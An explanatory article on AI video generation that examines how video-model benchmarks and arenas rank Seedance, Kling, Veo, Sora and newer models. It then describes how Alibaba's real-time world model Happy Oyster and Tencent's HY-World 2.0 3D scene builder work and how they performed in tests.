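An arena vote does not show what a model is good at, so companies use sets of prompts sorted by type, such as ByteDance's SeedVideoBench 2.0, and score the clips on separate qualities. Software measures the more objective qualities, such as whether movement is stable. Experts, some from advertising and game production, judge matters of taste without knowing which model made the clip. Scores run from 1 to 5.

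| Text-to-video | Seedance 2.0 | Kling 3.0 | Veo 3.1 | Sora 2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 3.75 | 3.10 | 2.73 | 2.69 |
| Following the prompt (picture) | 3.43 | 2.78 | 2.59 | 2.81 |
| Visual appeal | 3.67 | 3.36 | 2.88 | 2.82 |
| Sound quality | 3.63 | 2.74 | 2.62 | 2.76 |
| Sound in time with the picture | 3.75 | 2.78 | 2.54 | 2.65 |
| Following the prompt (sound) | 3.56 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 2.92 |

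Small differences on the five-point scale correspond to large differences in the share of usable clips. ByteDance counts a clip as usable if it scores at least 3. By that standard, 98% of Seedance's clips had usable motion, compared with 83% for Kling 3.0, 67% for Veo 3.1 and 65% for Sora 2 Pro. Only about one in ten of Seedance's clips got the top score of 5 for motion, and none of Veo's or Sora's did.

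ByteDance's result deserves some suspicion because the company chose the prompts, scored the videos and came top, and it developed Seedance with the same kinds of task in mind. Still, the result broadly agrees with the arenas, which ByteDance does not control, though they support the order of the models better than the size of the gaps between them. On Artificial Analysis, with sound, Seedance is far ahead of Kling 3.0 and Veo 3.1, which are level with each other, and Sora 2 Pro is about 20 points below them.

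ByteDance also published results that favour its rivals. Sora 2 Pro ranked second to Seedance among the leading models at following written instructions, for both picture and sound. It beat Seedance at this on two of the 30 types of prompt, abstract challenges (4.17 to 3.86) and framing and composition (3.50 to 3.13). Veo 3.1 won a third type, in which animals or objects move like people.

These wins come from very few clips. Seven clips totaling 27 points would average 3.86, and six totaling 25 would average 4.17, so Sora seems to be missing one clip in that category. If Sora had a seventh clip that scored the minimum of 1, its average would have dropped to 3.71 and Seedance would have won. Most of Seedance's wins in single categories are just as fragile. The totals are much more reliable because they cover about 300 clips for each model.

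### What the prompts do to a ranking

Other clips are missing too. ByteDance's percentages for the picture are consistent with 326 clips from Seedance and Kling, but only 315 from Sora and 289 from Veo. ByteDance does not explain the difference. The American services may have refused some prompts or failed to complete them, and ByteDance seems to have left those prompts out of those services' averages.

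That choice helped Veo. If ByteDance had counted the 37 missing clips as failures, the share of Veo's clips with usable motion would have been 60%, not 67%. Ignoring the refusals makes sense for judging how good Veo's clips look, but counting them is more useful to a film-maker who has to deliver a particular scene.

The Chinese benchmark SuperCLUE gave a zero whenever a model could not produce a result in its October test of clips made from a starting picture, according to 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026). Seedance 2.5, Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash and PixVerse V6 lost some points this way because of their limits on real people, maximum clip lengths and content filters. Seedance scored 64.63 out of 100, behind Alibaba's Wan 3.0 at 66.63. 快科技 does not give the number of zeros, but if Seedance had received one on just one prompt in 20, its average on the rest would have been 68.0, above Wan's score.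 The filters that ByteDance added after Hollywood's complaints can therefore lower Seedance's rank without making its videos worse.

Language also affects the results. Four of the 17 types of sound prompt in ByteDance's test are specifically Chinese: dialects, conversations, variety shows and opera. In following instructions, Seedance beat Sora 2 Pro by 1.17 points on Chinese opera, 0.61 on English, and only 0.04 on singing and rap. Sora would have been much closer in a test with more songs and no opera, but it still would not have come first, because Seedance led in every one of those categories.

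The winner can also depend on how a test weights its parts. MiniMax H3 came first in SuperCLUE's test with 71.46, the plain average of its scores for basic abilities (67.10) and practical applications (75.82). Wan 3.0 scored 68.51 on basic abilities, so it would have ranked above H3 if only those had counted.

Arenas also choose the prompts, and smaller arenas can produce odd results. In June, LLM Stats' *Best AI for Video Generation in 2026* (2026) ranked Kling 3 first, LTX-2 Fast second and HappyHorse third. In Artificial Analysis's ranking for video with sound, LTX-2 Fast was 282 points below HappyHorse, so it should have won only about one in six votes between the two. The two rankings cannot both be right about the same clips, so the prompts, settings or voters must have been very different.

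### Resolution and clip length

Resolution has little effect on a model's score. On 8 April, Arena scored Veo 3.1 at 1371 in 1080p and 1369 at its ordinary setting. Kling 3.0's 1080p version was 6 points ahead of its 720p version on Artificial Analysis. Seedance 2.0, running at 720p, beat all of them. Voters watch two clips side by side in a browser, each in a fairly small window, where a stumbling dancer is much more obvious than a slightly soft background. The results might be different on a cinema screen.

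Advertised resolutions and lengths are also hard to compare. According to Le Recul's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash VS Wan 3.0* (2026), a French comparison based on the companies' documentation, Google's 4K video is enlarged from a lower resolution. Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash offers 40 seconds by joining ten-second shots, whereas Wan 3.0 makes 30 seconds in one piece.

Longer clips are harder to generate well because there is more time for a fault to appear. Suppose a visible fault has a 2% chance of appearing in any second. A five-second clip would have a 90% chance of having no faults, and a 30-second clip would have only a 55% chance. A ranking based on short clips can therefore miss a new model's main improvement.

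This may have happened to Seedance 2.5. It makes longer clips and accepts more reference inputs than Seedance 2.0, but it ranked one place below that model on Arena in November. ByteDance's two leading entries in the September table, presumably the same two models, were 3 points apart. If voters see ordinary clips made from a single prompt, they can't see most of what ByteDance added.

Arenas also don't count failed attempts, so a model that makes an excellent clip one time in three could rank well and still be a poor choice for someone with a deadline. Creators complain that a character's face changes between shots, that products don't match the reference picture and that Chinese shop signs turn into nonsense, according to DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*. The column therefore set out to test which model most reliably delivers a usable video, taking retries and waiting time into account.

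### The rankings in November 2026

Around the start of September, the leaders from April had newer rivals. Two Google models led Arena's text-to-video ranking with 1515 and 1511 points. Alibaba and the German company Black Forest Labs followed with 1494, then Elon Musk's SpaceXAI with 1491 and ByteDance with 1482. The margins of error for the top five overlapped, and the leader had only 1,777 votes.

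On 5 November, Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash took first place on both of Arena's video lists, DoNews reported. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) listed Seedance 2.0 sixth, Seedance 2.5 seventh and Wan 3.0 eighth for the week of 9 to 15 November. Its headline placed Chinese models in the top five for video, but the article names none above sixth.

Sand.ai, the Chinese start-up that had helped make daVinci-MagiHuman, released a far larger model called MAGI-2, with 480 billion parameters. 量子位's *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026) reported on 26 November that MAGI-2 had reached first place at Artificial Analysis for clips that start from a picture. The model makes 30 seconds of 1080p video in one pass and accepts up to 20 reference inputs. In a company demonstration, it solved a sudoku puzzle within a video, given only an instruction and a picture of the grid. The article reads like an advertisement,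 but it credits the ranking to Artificial Analysis.

| Ranking | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, video, first half of November | Seedance 2.0 sixth, Seedance 2.5 seventh, Wan 3.0 eighth | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash first on 5 November |
| Artificial Analysis, picture to video, 26 November | MAGI-2 first | – |
| SuperCLUE, picture to video, 23 October | MiniMax H3 71.46, Wan 3.0 66.63, Seedance 2.5 64.63, Kling V3 Pro 64.06 | Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash 67.38, Grok Imagine Video 1.5 65.79 |

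SuperCLUE lists foreign models only for reference. It treats scores less than a point apart as equal, so Google and Alibaba tied for second place in October. The published results did not include their newest rivals, Kling 4.0, which had opened fully only on 15 October, and MAGI-2, which was not yet in its final form.

Open models have also caught up. In the Artificial Analysis table from about May, the best open model with sound was 235 points behind the leaders. By mid-November, at least one open model was in the top three for quality, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026), which summarises a ranking built on Artificial Analysis scores but does not name the model. It could plausibly be MiniMax H3, which Arena lists under a community licence. Sand.ai has said it will release MAGI-2's weights as soon as it can, which would let anyone with enough chips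 run a model that has led one of the main rankings.

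## How Alibaba's Happy Oyster generates a world in real time

Happy Oyster generates video while the user watches, and it changes the video in response to key presses, words or pictures. The video continues until the user stops or the time runs out, unlike clips from Alibaba's video generator, HappyHorse-1.0, which have a fixed ending. Alibaba began a closed test of Happy Oyster on 16 April 2026.

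### Exploring a world and directing a scene

The April version had two modes. In Wandering mode, the user describes a place or uploads a picture of one and walks through it, while the model fills in what lies beyond the picture's edges. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba launches HappyOyster* gives no time limit for this mode, but Outlook Business' *What Is Alibaba’s Happy Oyster AI* cites Alibaba for a limit of one minute at 480p, with sound.

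In Directing mode, the user can use text, speech or a picture while a scene plays to change the camera angle or the story's direction, or to give a character something to do. A session can last up to three minutes, at 480p or 720p.

Alibaba released Happy Oyster 1.0 on 17 June and renamed Wandering mode "Adventure". The Chinese technology publication 新智元 reported in *阿里又放大招！* (2026) that a session could now last more than a minute and that characters could run, crouch, jump, fight and drive vehicles. In Directing mode, users could pause the scene, go back to an earlier moment and take the story in a different direction without losing the first version. They could also upload a picture to keep a character's appearance consistent for the full three minutes. Anyone with a phone number could register on the Chinese website.

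The *Happy Oyster* page from fal, a company that sells access to AI models, lists the settings for a session, and a longer fal guide explains the order of events. The software first takes between about 30 seconds and two minutes to prepare the world, and real-time generation starts only after that. The video reaches the user's browser through WebRTC, a technology that many video-calling services use. Alibaba's servers do the heavy computing, so the user needs only a good connection.

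In Adventure mode, the browser sends a short command whenever the user presses or releases a key, for example to walk forward while turning right. In Directing mode, it sends a sentence, such as an instruction to make a robotic dinosaur appear.

Users can return to a world later, but fal does not explain what the system saves. It may save only the description and the opening picture, in which case a user who turns the same corner again could find something different.

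### Producing video as a stream

An ordinary video generator produces all the frames of a clip together, so the first frame can depend on the last, but the user cannot direct the video partway through.

Happy Oyster learned a different task. Given the present state of the world and the user's latest action, it predicts what comes next. Alibaba has disclosed little about how it does this, beyond training on long videos and building commands, text and pictures into the model itself. 新智元's article reads like an advertisement, but it gives more technical detail, and according to 新智元 the model repeats four steps:

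1. It holds a compact summary of the world in latent form.
2. It takes in the user's latest command. Key presses and sentences go through the same interface, so the model does not need a separate animation for each key.
3. It generates the next stretch of picture and sound together.
4. It updates the summary and passes it on to the next stretch.

This design would explain the pause and rewind functions, because a program can save each summary and later reload an old one, much as a game loads a saved position.

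Happy Oyster probably saves its state every four seconds in Directing mode. In the developer interface, according to fal, the position snaps to blocks of four seconds when a user rewinds. A developer can also submit a script of up to 45 acts, and 45 four-second blocks make exactly three minutes, the limit for Directing mode. The model may also generate video in four-second stretches, though it could generate shorter ones and save less often.

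Published research on other models is the best guide to how such a system works internally. *Ripple* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that also streams picture and sound block by block. The researchers work mainly at China Telecom's AI company and the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology, and nothing shows that Alibaba uses their method.

Ripple has to connect each new block to the earlier video without processing that video again. Once a block is finished, its tokens' attention keys and values no longer change, so the program can store them in a cache and reuse them when it generates later blocks.

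If the cache kept everything, it would soon slow the model down. At Seedance 1.0's compression rate, three minutes of 480p video at 24 frames a second would come to about 1.75 million tokens, and the last frames would take far longer to generate than the first. Ripple keeps the cache small by having each new block draw on only the first block, the block just before it, and a memory of everything in between. The first block anchors the look of the scene.

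The memory has a fixed size of 512 tokens for the picture and 32 for the sound. When a block drops out of the cache, the model extracts a short summary of it and blends that into the memory:

new memory = 0.9 × old memory + 0.1 × summary of the departing block

The program then rescales the result to keep the numbers in a steady range. Ignoring this rescaling, a block's share of the memory halves after about seven more blocks and falls to a tenth after 22. The sound and picture memories also exchange information, which helps keep a voice matched to a face.

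Ripple handles new instructions more crudely. When the user changes the prompt, it resets both memories to zero so that old content does not interfere with the new request. The scene continues from the latest block, but anything stored only in the memories is lost. This would be a poor fit for Directing mode, where a user might ask a character to fetch a lamp last seen two minutes earlier.

### The time available for each frame

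Happy Oyster's frame rate is unclear, so suppose it is 24 frames a second, a common rate for film. The system then has about 42 milliseconds for each frame. If its encoder groups four frames into one set of latents, as Seedance 1.0's does, the system has about 167 milliseconds for each set.

Suppose that one run of the network over one set of latents takes 30 milliseconds. The figure is invented, but others would give a similar comparison. An ordinary diffusion model that needs 50 steps would take 1,500 milliseconds, nine times the time available. A distilled model with four steps would take 120 milliseconds, leaving 47 for the decoder and everything else.

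The compact latents are just as necessary. Seedance 1.0 turns each set of four 480p frames into 1,620 tokens. Using one token per pixel would take about 1.66 million, or 1,024 times as many. Even if computing time grew only in proportion to the number of tokens, a single step would take 31 seconds.

A higher resolution quickly uses up the remaining time. A 720p picture needs 3,600 tokens for each set, so four steps would take about 267 milliseconds and miss the deadline unless several chips shared the work. This may be why Wandering mode ran at 480p in April, although Alibaba has not given a reason.

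Ripple shows that such speeds are possible on ordinary equipment. Ding and colleagues distilled a four-step student from LTX-2.3, an open model that generates whole clips. The student produces about 28 frames a second at 480p on one Nvidia H100 chip. The teacher is more than 15 times slower, at fewer than two frames a second.

Video can play smoothly and still respond slowly to commands. If a model works in four-second blocks, a command that arrives just after a block has begun may have to wait four seconds. Shorter blocks reduce this delay but give the model less room to plan a movement. A delay of several seconds would make walking with keys unpleasant, so Adventure mode probably uses blocks much shorter than four seconds.

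### Drift and forgetting

A streaming model builds each new stretch of video on its own earlier output, so its mistakes carry forward and can gradually grow, a problem called drift. If a window comes out slightly crooked, the next block starts from that crooked window and may bend it a little more.

Small errors add up when they go in the same direction. If each four-second block made a character's nose 1% longer, the nose would be 56% longer after three minutes. If each block were equally likely to make it 1% longer or 1% shorter, the typical change would be only about 7%. Drift is worst where the model has a consistent bias, for example towards stronger colours or smoother skin.

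Part of the problem comes from training. A model trained only on real video doesn't learn to recover from its own errors, because the earlier frames it is given contain none. A method called Self-Forcing addresses this by training the model on sequences it has generated itself. Ding and colleagues use a version of it for Ripple. Their model also updates its memory during this training, so it learns to work with the imperfect memories it will have in use.

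A different fault, forgetting, occurs when the model loses track of something outside the picture. When the user turns away from a red door, only the stored state can preserve it. A fixed-size summary has to lose some information each time it takes in more. If it has lost the door, the model will generate a plausible wall when the user turns back, and each frame may still look perfect. A stored 3D scene, such as those from Tencent's HY-World 2.0 or the American company World Labs' Marble, avoids this because it records the door's position.

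To keep people and objects consistent, Happy Oyster mainly relies on a set of references that the model can use throughout the session. 新智元 compares them to identity cards for people and important objects. A character who walks out of view and comes back a few minutes later should have the same face and clothes. This should work well for a hero or a sword with its own reference, but less well for the street behind them, which has none.

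### How Happy Oyster performed in StreamAV-Bench

The best independent evidence comes from *StreamAV-Bench* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which tested Happy Oyster through its official website, along with 12 other streaming systems. Most of the researchers work at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence or Peking University. One works at Kling, a rival of Alibaba's, but Kling had no system in the test.

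Each system generated three minutes of video with sound for each of 320 scenarios. Half the scenarios had a single prompt, and the rest had an opening prompt followed by a new instruction every 30 seconds, which could change the picture, the sound or both. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored many of the results from 1 to 5, using checklists that experts had verified. People also compared videos from 60 of the scenarios, and their preferences ranked the systems in much the same order.

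| | Happy Oyster | Average of 13 systems | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture changes that succeeded | 52% | 24% | Happy Oyster |
| Sound changes that succeeded | 49% | 33% | Happy Oyster |
| Delay before a picture change | 14.5 seconds | 13.5 seconds | SWIFT, 10.3 seconds |
| Delay before a sound change | 13.6 seconds | 12.4 seconds | OmniForcing, 7.9 seconds |
| Shift in visual quality over three minutes | 0.42 points | 0.36 points | Causal-Forcing, 0.19 points |

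Happy Oyster followed instructions more reliably than any other system in the test, but it still missed about half of them. Its sound also scored highest for quality. Ten of the 13 systems used a second model to add sound, and these did much worse when an instruction changed the sound.

The delays are hard to reconcile with Alibaba's statement that the world responds immediately. Some of the 14 seconds may be the time the action itself takes, such as a man crossing the room to sit down. The delays cover only typed instructions that succeeded. Liu and colleagues did not test movement with keys, where Happy Oyster may react much faster.

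On drift, Happy Oyster was slightly worse than average. The measure compares the first 30 seconds with the last 30 and counts a change in either direction, so it can also rise when a video improves. Visual quality got worse over time in ten of the 13 systems, however, so most of the shift was probably decline. Liu and colleagues give results for shorter periods only as averages across all the systems:

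| Length of video | Average shift in visual quality |
|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.313 points |
| 120 seconds | 0.347 points |
| 180 seconds | 0.361 points |

The third minute added much less than might be expected if errors accumulated at a steady rate. But even two parts of a perfectly stable video would get slightly different scores, so some of the 0.313 is probably ordinary variation rather than drift.

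Happy Oyster's characters changed in appearance more than those of most systems. It scored 0.90 for how consistent the main subject looks from start to finish, compared with 0.99 for the best systems. The gap may exaggerate the fault, because such measures tend to favour videos with little movement, and Happy Oyster carried out more of the visual changes it was asked for.

Memory was difficult for every system. Happy Oyster scored highest on instructions that depended on something from earlier in the session, but its score was only 2.82 out of 5. The average was 2.48 when the instruction referred to the previous step and 2.32 when it referred further back. Alibaba's claim that a world stays coherent for minutes is therefore only partly true so far, since the scene usually remains recognisable but the model often fails to use what happened earlier.

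### Comparison with Google's Genie 4

Google announced Genie 4, the latest in its Genie series of live world models, in late October 2026, six months after Happy Oyster's first test. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, the model generates a world from text or a picture, and users can explore and change that world as it runs.

| | Happy Oyster 1.0 | Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Keys in Adventure mode, instructions in Directing mode | Exploring and changing the world in real time |
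| Duration | More than one minute in Adventure mode, three minutes in Directing mode | Visible faults in longer sessions |
| Sound | Generated with the picture | Generated with the picture, including characters who speak |
| Memory | A compact state and reference pictures | Gemini models that plan in the background |
| Access | Public website in China, limited test for developers | Selected testers |

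Happy Oyster had sound from the start, and Google's Genie has since caught up. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that Genie 4 is Google's first real-time world model that generates its own audio.

Google and Alibaba take different approaches to memory. gen-ai.news' *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (2026) describes how Google runs its Gemini models alongside the fast video model to keep the simulation consistent. A planner that reasons like a chatbot should be good at tracking facts, such as whether a character has already left the room, but it would be less useful for details that are hard to put into words, such as the exact pattern on a carpet. Happy Oyster's latent state and reference pictures may preserve appearance better, but it has no separate model to detect when the story stops making sense.

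Duration is harder to compare. Google's Genie 3, from August 2025, could keep a world consistent for a few minutes at 720p, about as long as Happy Oyster's Directing mode. Genie 4 still produces noticeable visual faults in longer sessions, so Google has not solved drift either.

Nobody appears to have tested Happy Oyster and Genie 4 on the same tasks. StreamAV-Bench came out before Genie 4 and did not include an earlier version of Genie. Alibaba has offered Happy Oyster to the public since June, while Google still describes Genie 4 as a research preview. Alibaba is therefore ahead in getting the technology to users, but this does not show which model is better.

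### What developers have done with Happy Oyster

Alibaba gave businesses and developers software kits for Android, iPhone and websites for the limited test on its Bailian platform in July, IT之家 reported. The kits handle the connection and display the video, and developers can use them to put a playable world or an interactive drama inside their own apps. Users can export a recording afterwards. Alibaba also suggested AI companions as a use.

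Most public examples are demonstrations. Those from 新智元 include a boxer who staggers back when hit, a torch that changes the light in a dungeon, a character who gets into a vintage car and drives away, and a palace drama with cats. They show what the model can do on a good attempt, but not how many attempts each took. No well-known game, series or app built on Happy Oyster appears to have come out by early December 2026.

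The delays in StreamAV-Bench suggest that interactive drama is a realistic use, because the current shot can continue during a wait of several seconds. Game-level design is probably realistic too, since a designer trying out an idea can repeat a failed instruction. A commercial game needs the same button to do the same thing every time, so a model that misses half of its typed instructions is not ready for that use, even if its movement keys work better.

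Live video also makes moderation harder. CapCut can check a finished Seedance clip before the user sees it, but a stream leaves very little time for that. fal checks the prompt and reference pictures before it builds a world, and its interface has a separate safety setting for instructions sent during a session. These checks can block a forbidden request, but not a protected character or a real person's face that the model generates unprompted.

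By November, fal had marked Happy Oyster as no longer supported, without giving a reason. Developers who had built on fal's interface would need another supplier. Bailian is the obvious choice, but it is unclear whether Alibaba has opened the test there to everyone since July.

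## How Tencent's HY-World 2.0 builds a 3D world from text or a picture

HY-World 2.0 turns a written description or a single picture into a 3D scene and saves it as a set of files. This takes about 12 minutes, so unlike with Alibaba's Happy Oyster, users can't direct the scene while the system makes it. Afterwards they can explore it for as long as they like.

Tencent had already tried both kinds of world model. HY-World 1.0 built stored scenes, and HY-World 1.5 streamed live video that responded to the user's actions. *HY-World 1.5* lists slow generation and the lack of live interaction as the problems with version 1.0. Version 2.0 goes back to stored scenes, with a video model as one of its parts.

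Tencent describes four stages in its technical report, *HY-World 2.0*. Suppose a user starts with a photograph of a village street with a red car outside a bakery. The system has to invent the far side of the car, everything behind the photographer and whatever is round the corner, and make it all fit together.

### 3D Gaussian splatting

Video games usually build objects from flat triangles joined into a mesh. HY-World 2.0's scenes consist mainly of splats, which are small, soft blobs, and a scene often has more than a million of them. Each splat has a position, a size in three directions, a rotation, a colour and an opacity. It is densest at its centre and fades outwards along a bell curve, or Gaussian.

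To colour one pixel, the program takes the splats along the line of sight, from nearest to farthest, and blends them:

pixel colour = Σ *cₖ* × *aₖ* × *Tₖ*, where *T*₁ = 1 and *Tₖ*₊₁ = *Tₖ* × (1 − *aₖ*)

Here *cₖ* is the colour of splat *k*, *aₖ* is its opacity at that pixel, and *Tₖ* is the share of the view that the nearer splats leave uncovered. If three splats, from nearest to farthest, have opacities of 0.6, 0.5 and 1, they contribute 60%, 20% and 20% of the colour. Graphics chips do these sums quickly, so an ordinary gaming computer can show the scene from a new angle in real time.

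The program makes the splats from pictures. It starts with a rough set, draws the scene from a position where it already has a picture, compares the two and adjusts the splats to reduce the difference. It repeats this many times from many positions. One photograph is not enough, because splats that look right from one position can look like a shapeless cloud from another. Most of HY-World 2.0 is there to supply pictures from the other positions.

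### From a photograph to a panorama

The first model, HY-Pano 2.0, extends the photograph into a panorama that covers every direction around the camera, including the sky above and the ground below. The panorama is a flat image, stretched much like a map of the globe. A user who starts with text gets a panorama made directly from the description.

HY-World 1.0 used geometry to place the photograph in the panorama, so it needed the camera's focal length and angle of view. When this information was missing or wrong, as it is for many pictures, the panorama came out distorted. HY-Pano 2.0 doesn't need this camera data. It is a diffusion transformer that takes the photograph's latents and the panorama's noisy latents as one sequence of tokens. It learns from examples, through attention, where the photograph belongs in the panorama and how to bend it.

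Those examples are real panoramas and scenes rendered in Unreal Engine, a program for making games. Tencent removed panoramas that had visible seams or showed the camera equipment.

The left and right edges of the flat image meet in the real scene, so a house that crosses the join could have mismatched halves. To prevent this, the software copies a strip of latents from each edge to the other while the model removes noise, so the model treats the edges as adjacent. The software also blends the pixels across the join after decoding.

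### Planning the camera paths

A panorama shows the street from only one point, so the second stage, WorldNav, estimates the scene's shape and plans where a virtual camera should go to capture the rest.

WorldNav first cuts the panorama into 42 overlapping views. MoGe2, an existing program, normally uses 12, but Tencent raised the number to get better geometry. MoGe2 estimates the distance to each pixel, and the software adjusts the estimates until they agree where the views overlap. The result is a point cloud, a large set of points in space marking the visible surfaces. WorldNav leaves out the sky and the stray points that tend to appear at the edges of objects.

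Next, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, a model that understands pictures, finds landmarks and obstacles such as the car, and SAM3, another model, outlines them. Recast Navigation, a game development tool, maps the ground a character could walk on. WorldNav trims this map near obstacles to keep the camera from brushing against walls, and connects areas separated by gaps.

WorldNav then plans up to 35 paths of five kinds, all starting from the centre of the panorama.

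| Kind of path | Maximum | What the camera does |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 9 | Moves sideways and upwards round a point in each of three wide views |
| Surrounding | 5 | Circles an important object, such as the car |
| Reconstruction-aware | 10 | Visits surfaces that the panorama covers badly |
| Wandering | 3 | Goes to the farthest points it can reach |
| Aerial | 8 | Repeats the surrounding and wandering paths from a raised angle |

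WorldNav finds badly covered surfaces using a rough mesh made from the panorama. Where the car hides part of the bakery, the mesh has long, thin triangles stretched between the car's edge and the wall behind it. WorldNav detects these triangles by their shape, groups them and plans a camera path that shows what is behind the car. It also generates a text instruction for each path to guide the next model.

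### Generating the missing views

WorldStereo 2.0, a video model with about 17 billion weights, generates what the camera would see along each path. Its output has to be more geometrically consistent than ordinary generated video. Viewers may not mind if a wall bends slightly during a clip, but the final stage would treat the bend as part of the wall's shape.

Tencent's first change is to the compression. Ordinary video encoders, such as Seedance 1.0's, compress neighbouring frames together, which can cause motion blur and warped shapes when the camera moves fast, because the frames then have less in common. WorldStereo 2.0 instead generates keyframes, a few pictures spaced along the camera's path, and compresses each one separately. It needs no new encoder, because most video encoders already treat the first frame as a still picture. But the same number of tokens holds fewer frames, so Tencent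 spaces the keyframes further apart to cover the same path. It argues that the missing frames would mostly have repeated what the others show.

The camera also has to stay on its planned path, or the final stage would put the car and the bakery in the wrong places. To keep it there, the software draws the point cloud as it would look from each planned position. The model uses these rough pictures as a guide, along with numbers that describe the direction of the ray through each pixel.

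Even with perfect camera control, the paths could contradict each other because the model generates them separately. The bakery might be ten metres deep on one path and six on another. Tencent's remedy, which it calls global-geometric memory, uses the panorama's point cloud as a shared record of the overall shape.

In early training, the model received only points estimated from the starting view. These were often wrong, so it learned to use them only as a loose guide. To make it rely on them more, Tencent trained it further with point clouds that also included points from the views it had to generate. To prepare the model for imperfect clouds, the researchers blurred the edges in half of the depth maps and added false floating points to a tenth of the examples. Stronger distortions worsened the results because the model again stopped following the shape given by the points.

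A point cloud is too coarse to preserve the lettering on the bakery's sign, so WorldStereo 2.0 has a second memory that stores earlier views. This collection starts with views cut from the panorama and grows as the model generates more. Before generating a path, the software searches the collection for pictures that show the same part of the scene. It places each one beside the frame it matches, like the two halves of a double-width picture, and gives both the same position in time. Attention can then carry details from the old view to the new one, so the sign's lettering stays the same between paths.

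Copying from earlier views can also spread their mistakes. During training, Tencent blurred some of the retrieved pictures and changed their colours so the model would learn to cope with imperfect ones.

The last change saves time by distilling the model into a student that needs only four steps. To train the student, Tencent compares the predictions of two copies of the original model. One copy stays fixed and represents the results Tencent wants, while the other keeps learning to imitate the student's current output. The difference between their predictions shows how the student should change. Tencent updates the second copy five times for each update of the student. For the first WorldStereo, Tencent distilled only the camera control, not the memory. This time it trained both together and reports that both improved.

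### Building the scene

The fourth stage starts with WorldMirror 2.0, a smaller model with about 1.2 billion weights. It uses the generated keyframes and their camera positions to estimate how far away each surface is and which way it faces.

These distances are consistent within a frame but may have the wrong scale. The software corrects each frame against the panorama's point cloud:

corrected distance = *γ* × estimated distance + *β*

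If WorldMirror puts the car at 1 and the bakery at 2, and the point cloud has them at 5 and 9, then *γ* is 4 and *β* is 1. In practice, Tencent fits the inverse of the distance, which gives better results for nearby objects. A frame with few reliable points can produce absurd values, so the software compares all the frames and replaces the most unusual tenth of the corrections with values from nearby frames on the same path. It also drops the depth estimates of any path that seems wrong throughout.

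The program uses the combined points as its starting splats, then adjusts the splats to match the panorama and the generated keyframes. It checks distances and the directions of surfaces as well as colour.

Choosing how many splats to use is difficult because a hedge needs many more than a plain wall. If the program adds splats freely, some appear as specks floating in the sky, where it has no distances to check them against. Tencent lets the number grow everywhere except in the sky. It also gives each splat a learned probability of existing and rewards the program for using fewer. The program deletes any splat whose probability stays close to zero.

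Finally, the software extracts a mesh from the finished splats. Splats look convincing but have no solid surface, so a game needs the mesh to stop a character from walking through the bakery's walls.

WorldMirror 2.0 can reconstruct a real place directly from a video or several photographs, so users who have these don't need the system to invent a scene.

### Tests of the separate parts

Tencent tested each stage separately, mostly with automatic measures. For panoramas made from a picture, HY-Pano 2.0 beat HY-World 1.0 and two outside systems on all five measures. For panoramas made from text, it scored best on three of the five, and HY-World 1.0 scored best on the other two. Tencent shows the value of the camera paths only through example images. In these, scenes built from the panorama alone have large holes, and each kind of path fills in more of them.

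Tencent tested camera control on 100 pictures with difficult camera paths. WorldStereo 2.0 had the smallest errors of the six models tested. Its rotation error was 0.492, compared with 0.762 for the first WorldStereo and 3.481 for WorldPlay from HY-World 1.5. WorldPlay is at a disadvantage because it has to produce its frames in real time.

The evidence for compressing keyframes separately is weaker than Tencent suggests. When the researchers changed only the compression and kept the main network frozen, the rotation error stayed about the same and all three automatic picture-quality scores fell slightly. The large gains came after they also retrained much of the network. The rotation error then dropped to 0.492, and the visual quality score in a user study rose from 46% to 64%. But Tencent did not report results for a version with ordinary video compression and the same retraining, so the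 retraining may account for part of the gain.

The evidence for the memories is stronger. Tencent compared generated views with the correct ones using PSNR, a score in decibels that rises as two pictures become more alike. Adding both memories raised the score from 16.13 to 20.94, which means the average squared error fell by about two-thirds. Tencent added them together, so the test does not show how much each contributed. Placing the old views beside the new ones also worked better than adding them as extra moments in time, which scored 19.83 in a comparable set-up.

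Distillation made the model worse at following the path, which Tencent plays down by calling the result "comparable". The four-step model's pictures scored about as well as before, but its error in following the path rose from 0.041 to 0.072, no better than the 0.071 of the model without any memory.

### Reconstruction accuracy and running time

To test the geometry, Tencent gave each system single photographs from two standard collections of real scenes, Tanks and Temples and MipNeRF360. It turned the generated views into a point cloud and compared this with one made from many real photographs. The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of generated points that lie close to a real surface) with recall (the share of the real surface that the generated points cover).

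| F1 score | Tanks and Temples | MipNeRF360 |
|---|---|---|
| SEVA | 36.73 | 28.75 |
| Gen3C | 31.24 | 35.26 |
| Lyra | 32.54 | 36.05 |
| FlashWorld | 22.29 | 42.60 |
| WorldStereo 2.0 | 41.43 | 51.27 |
| WorldStereo 2.0, distilled | 43.16 | 50.52 |

At least two entries in the table contain a mistake. F1 can never exceed the average of precision and recall, but Tencent reports higher F1 scores for the distilled model on Tanks and Temples, where the average is 42.41, and for SEVA, where it is 34.47. The differences are small, and WorldStereo 2.0 would still come first.

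A score near 50 is less poor than it sounds because no system can know what the back of a building looks like from one photograph of its front. The test counts a believable invention as an error, so it measures how close each system comes to reality more than how good its scenes look.

WorldMirror 2.0 improved most on high-resolution pictures. The first version numbered the patches of a picture from the top left corner, so a larger picture had position numbers the model had not been trained on. Version 2.0 places every patch on a scale from −1 to 1, whatever the picture's size. At high resolution, the old version's score for recovering camera positions dropped from 86.13 to 66.29, while the new one scored 86.89. The old version is still better at one task, drawing new views directly, with a best PSNR of 21.34 against 20.14.

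Tencent also compared its final stage with a method called video2world, using 300 generated views of each scene. Video2world took about five hours to align the points, while Tencent's simpler correction took less than two minutes and gave similar results, judging by the pictures. In a separate test on ten scenes, limiting the splats reduced their average number from 6 million to 1.38 million and lowered PSNR by only 0.15 decibels.

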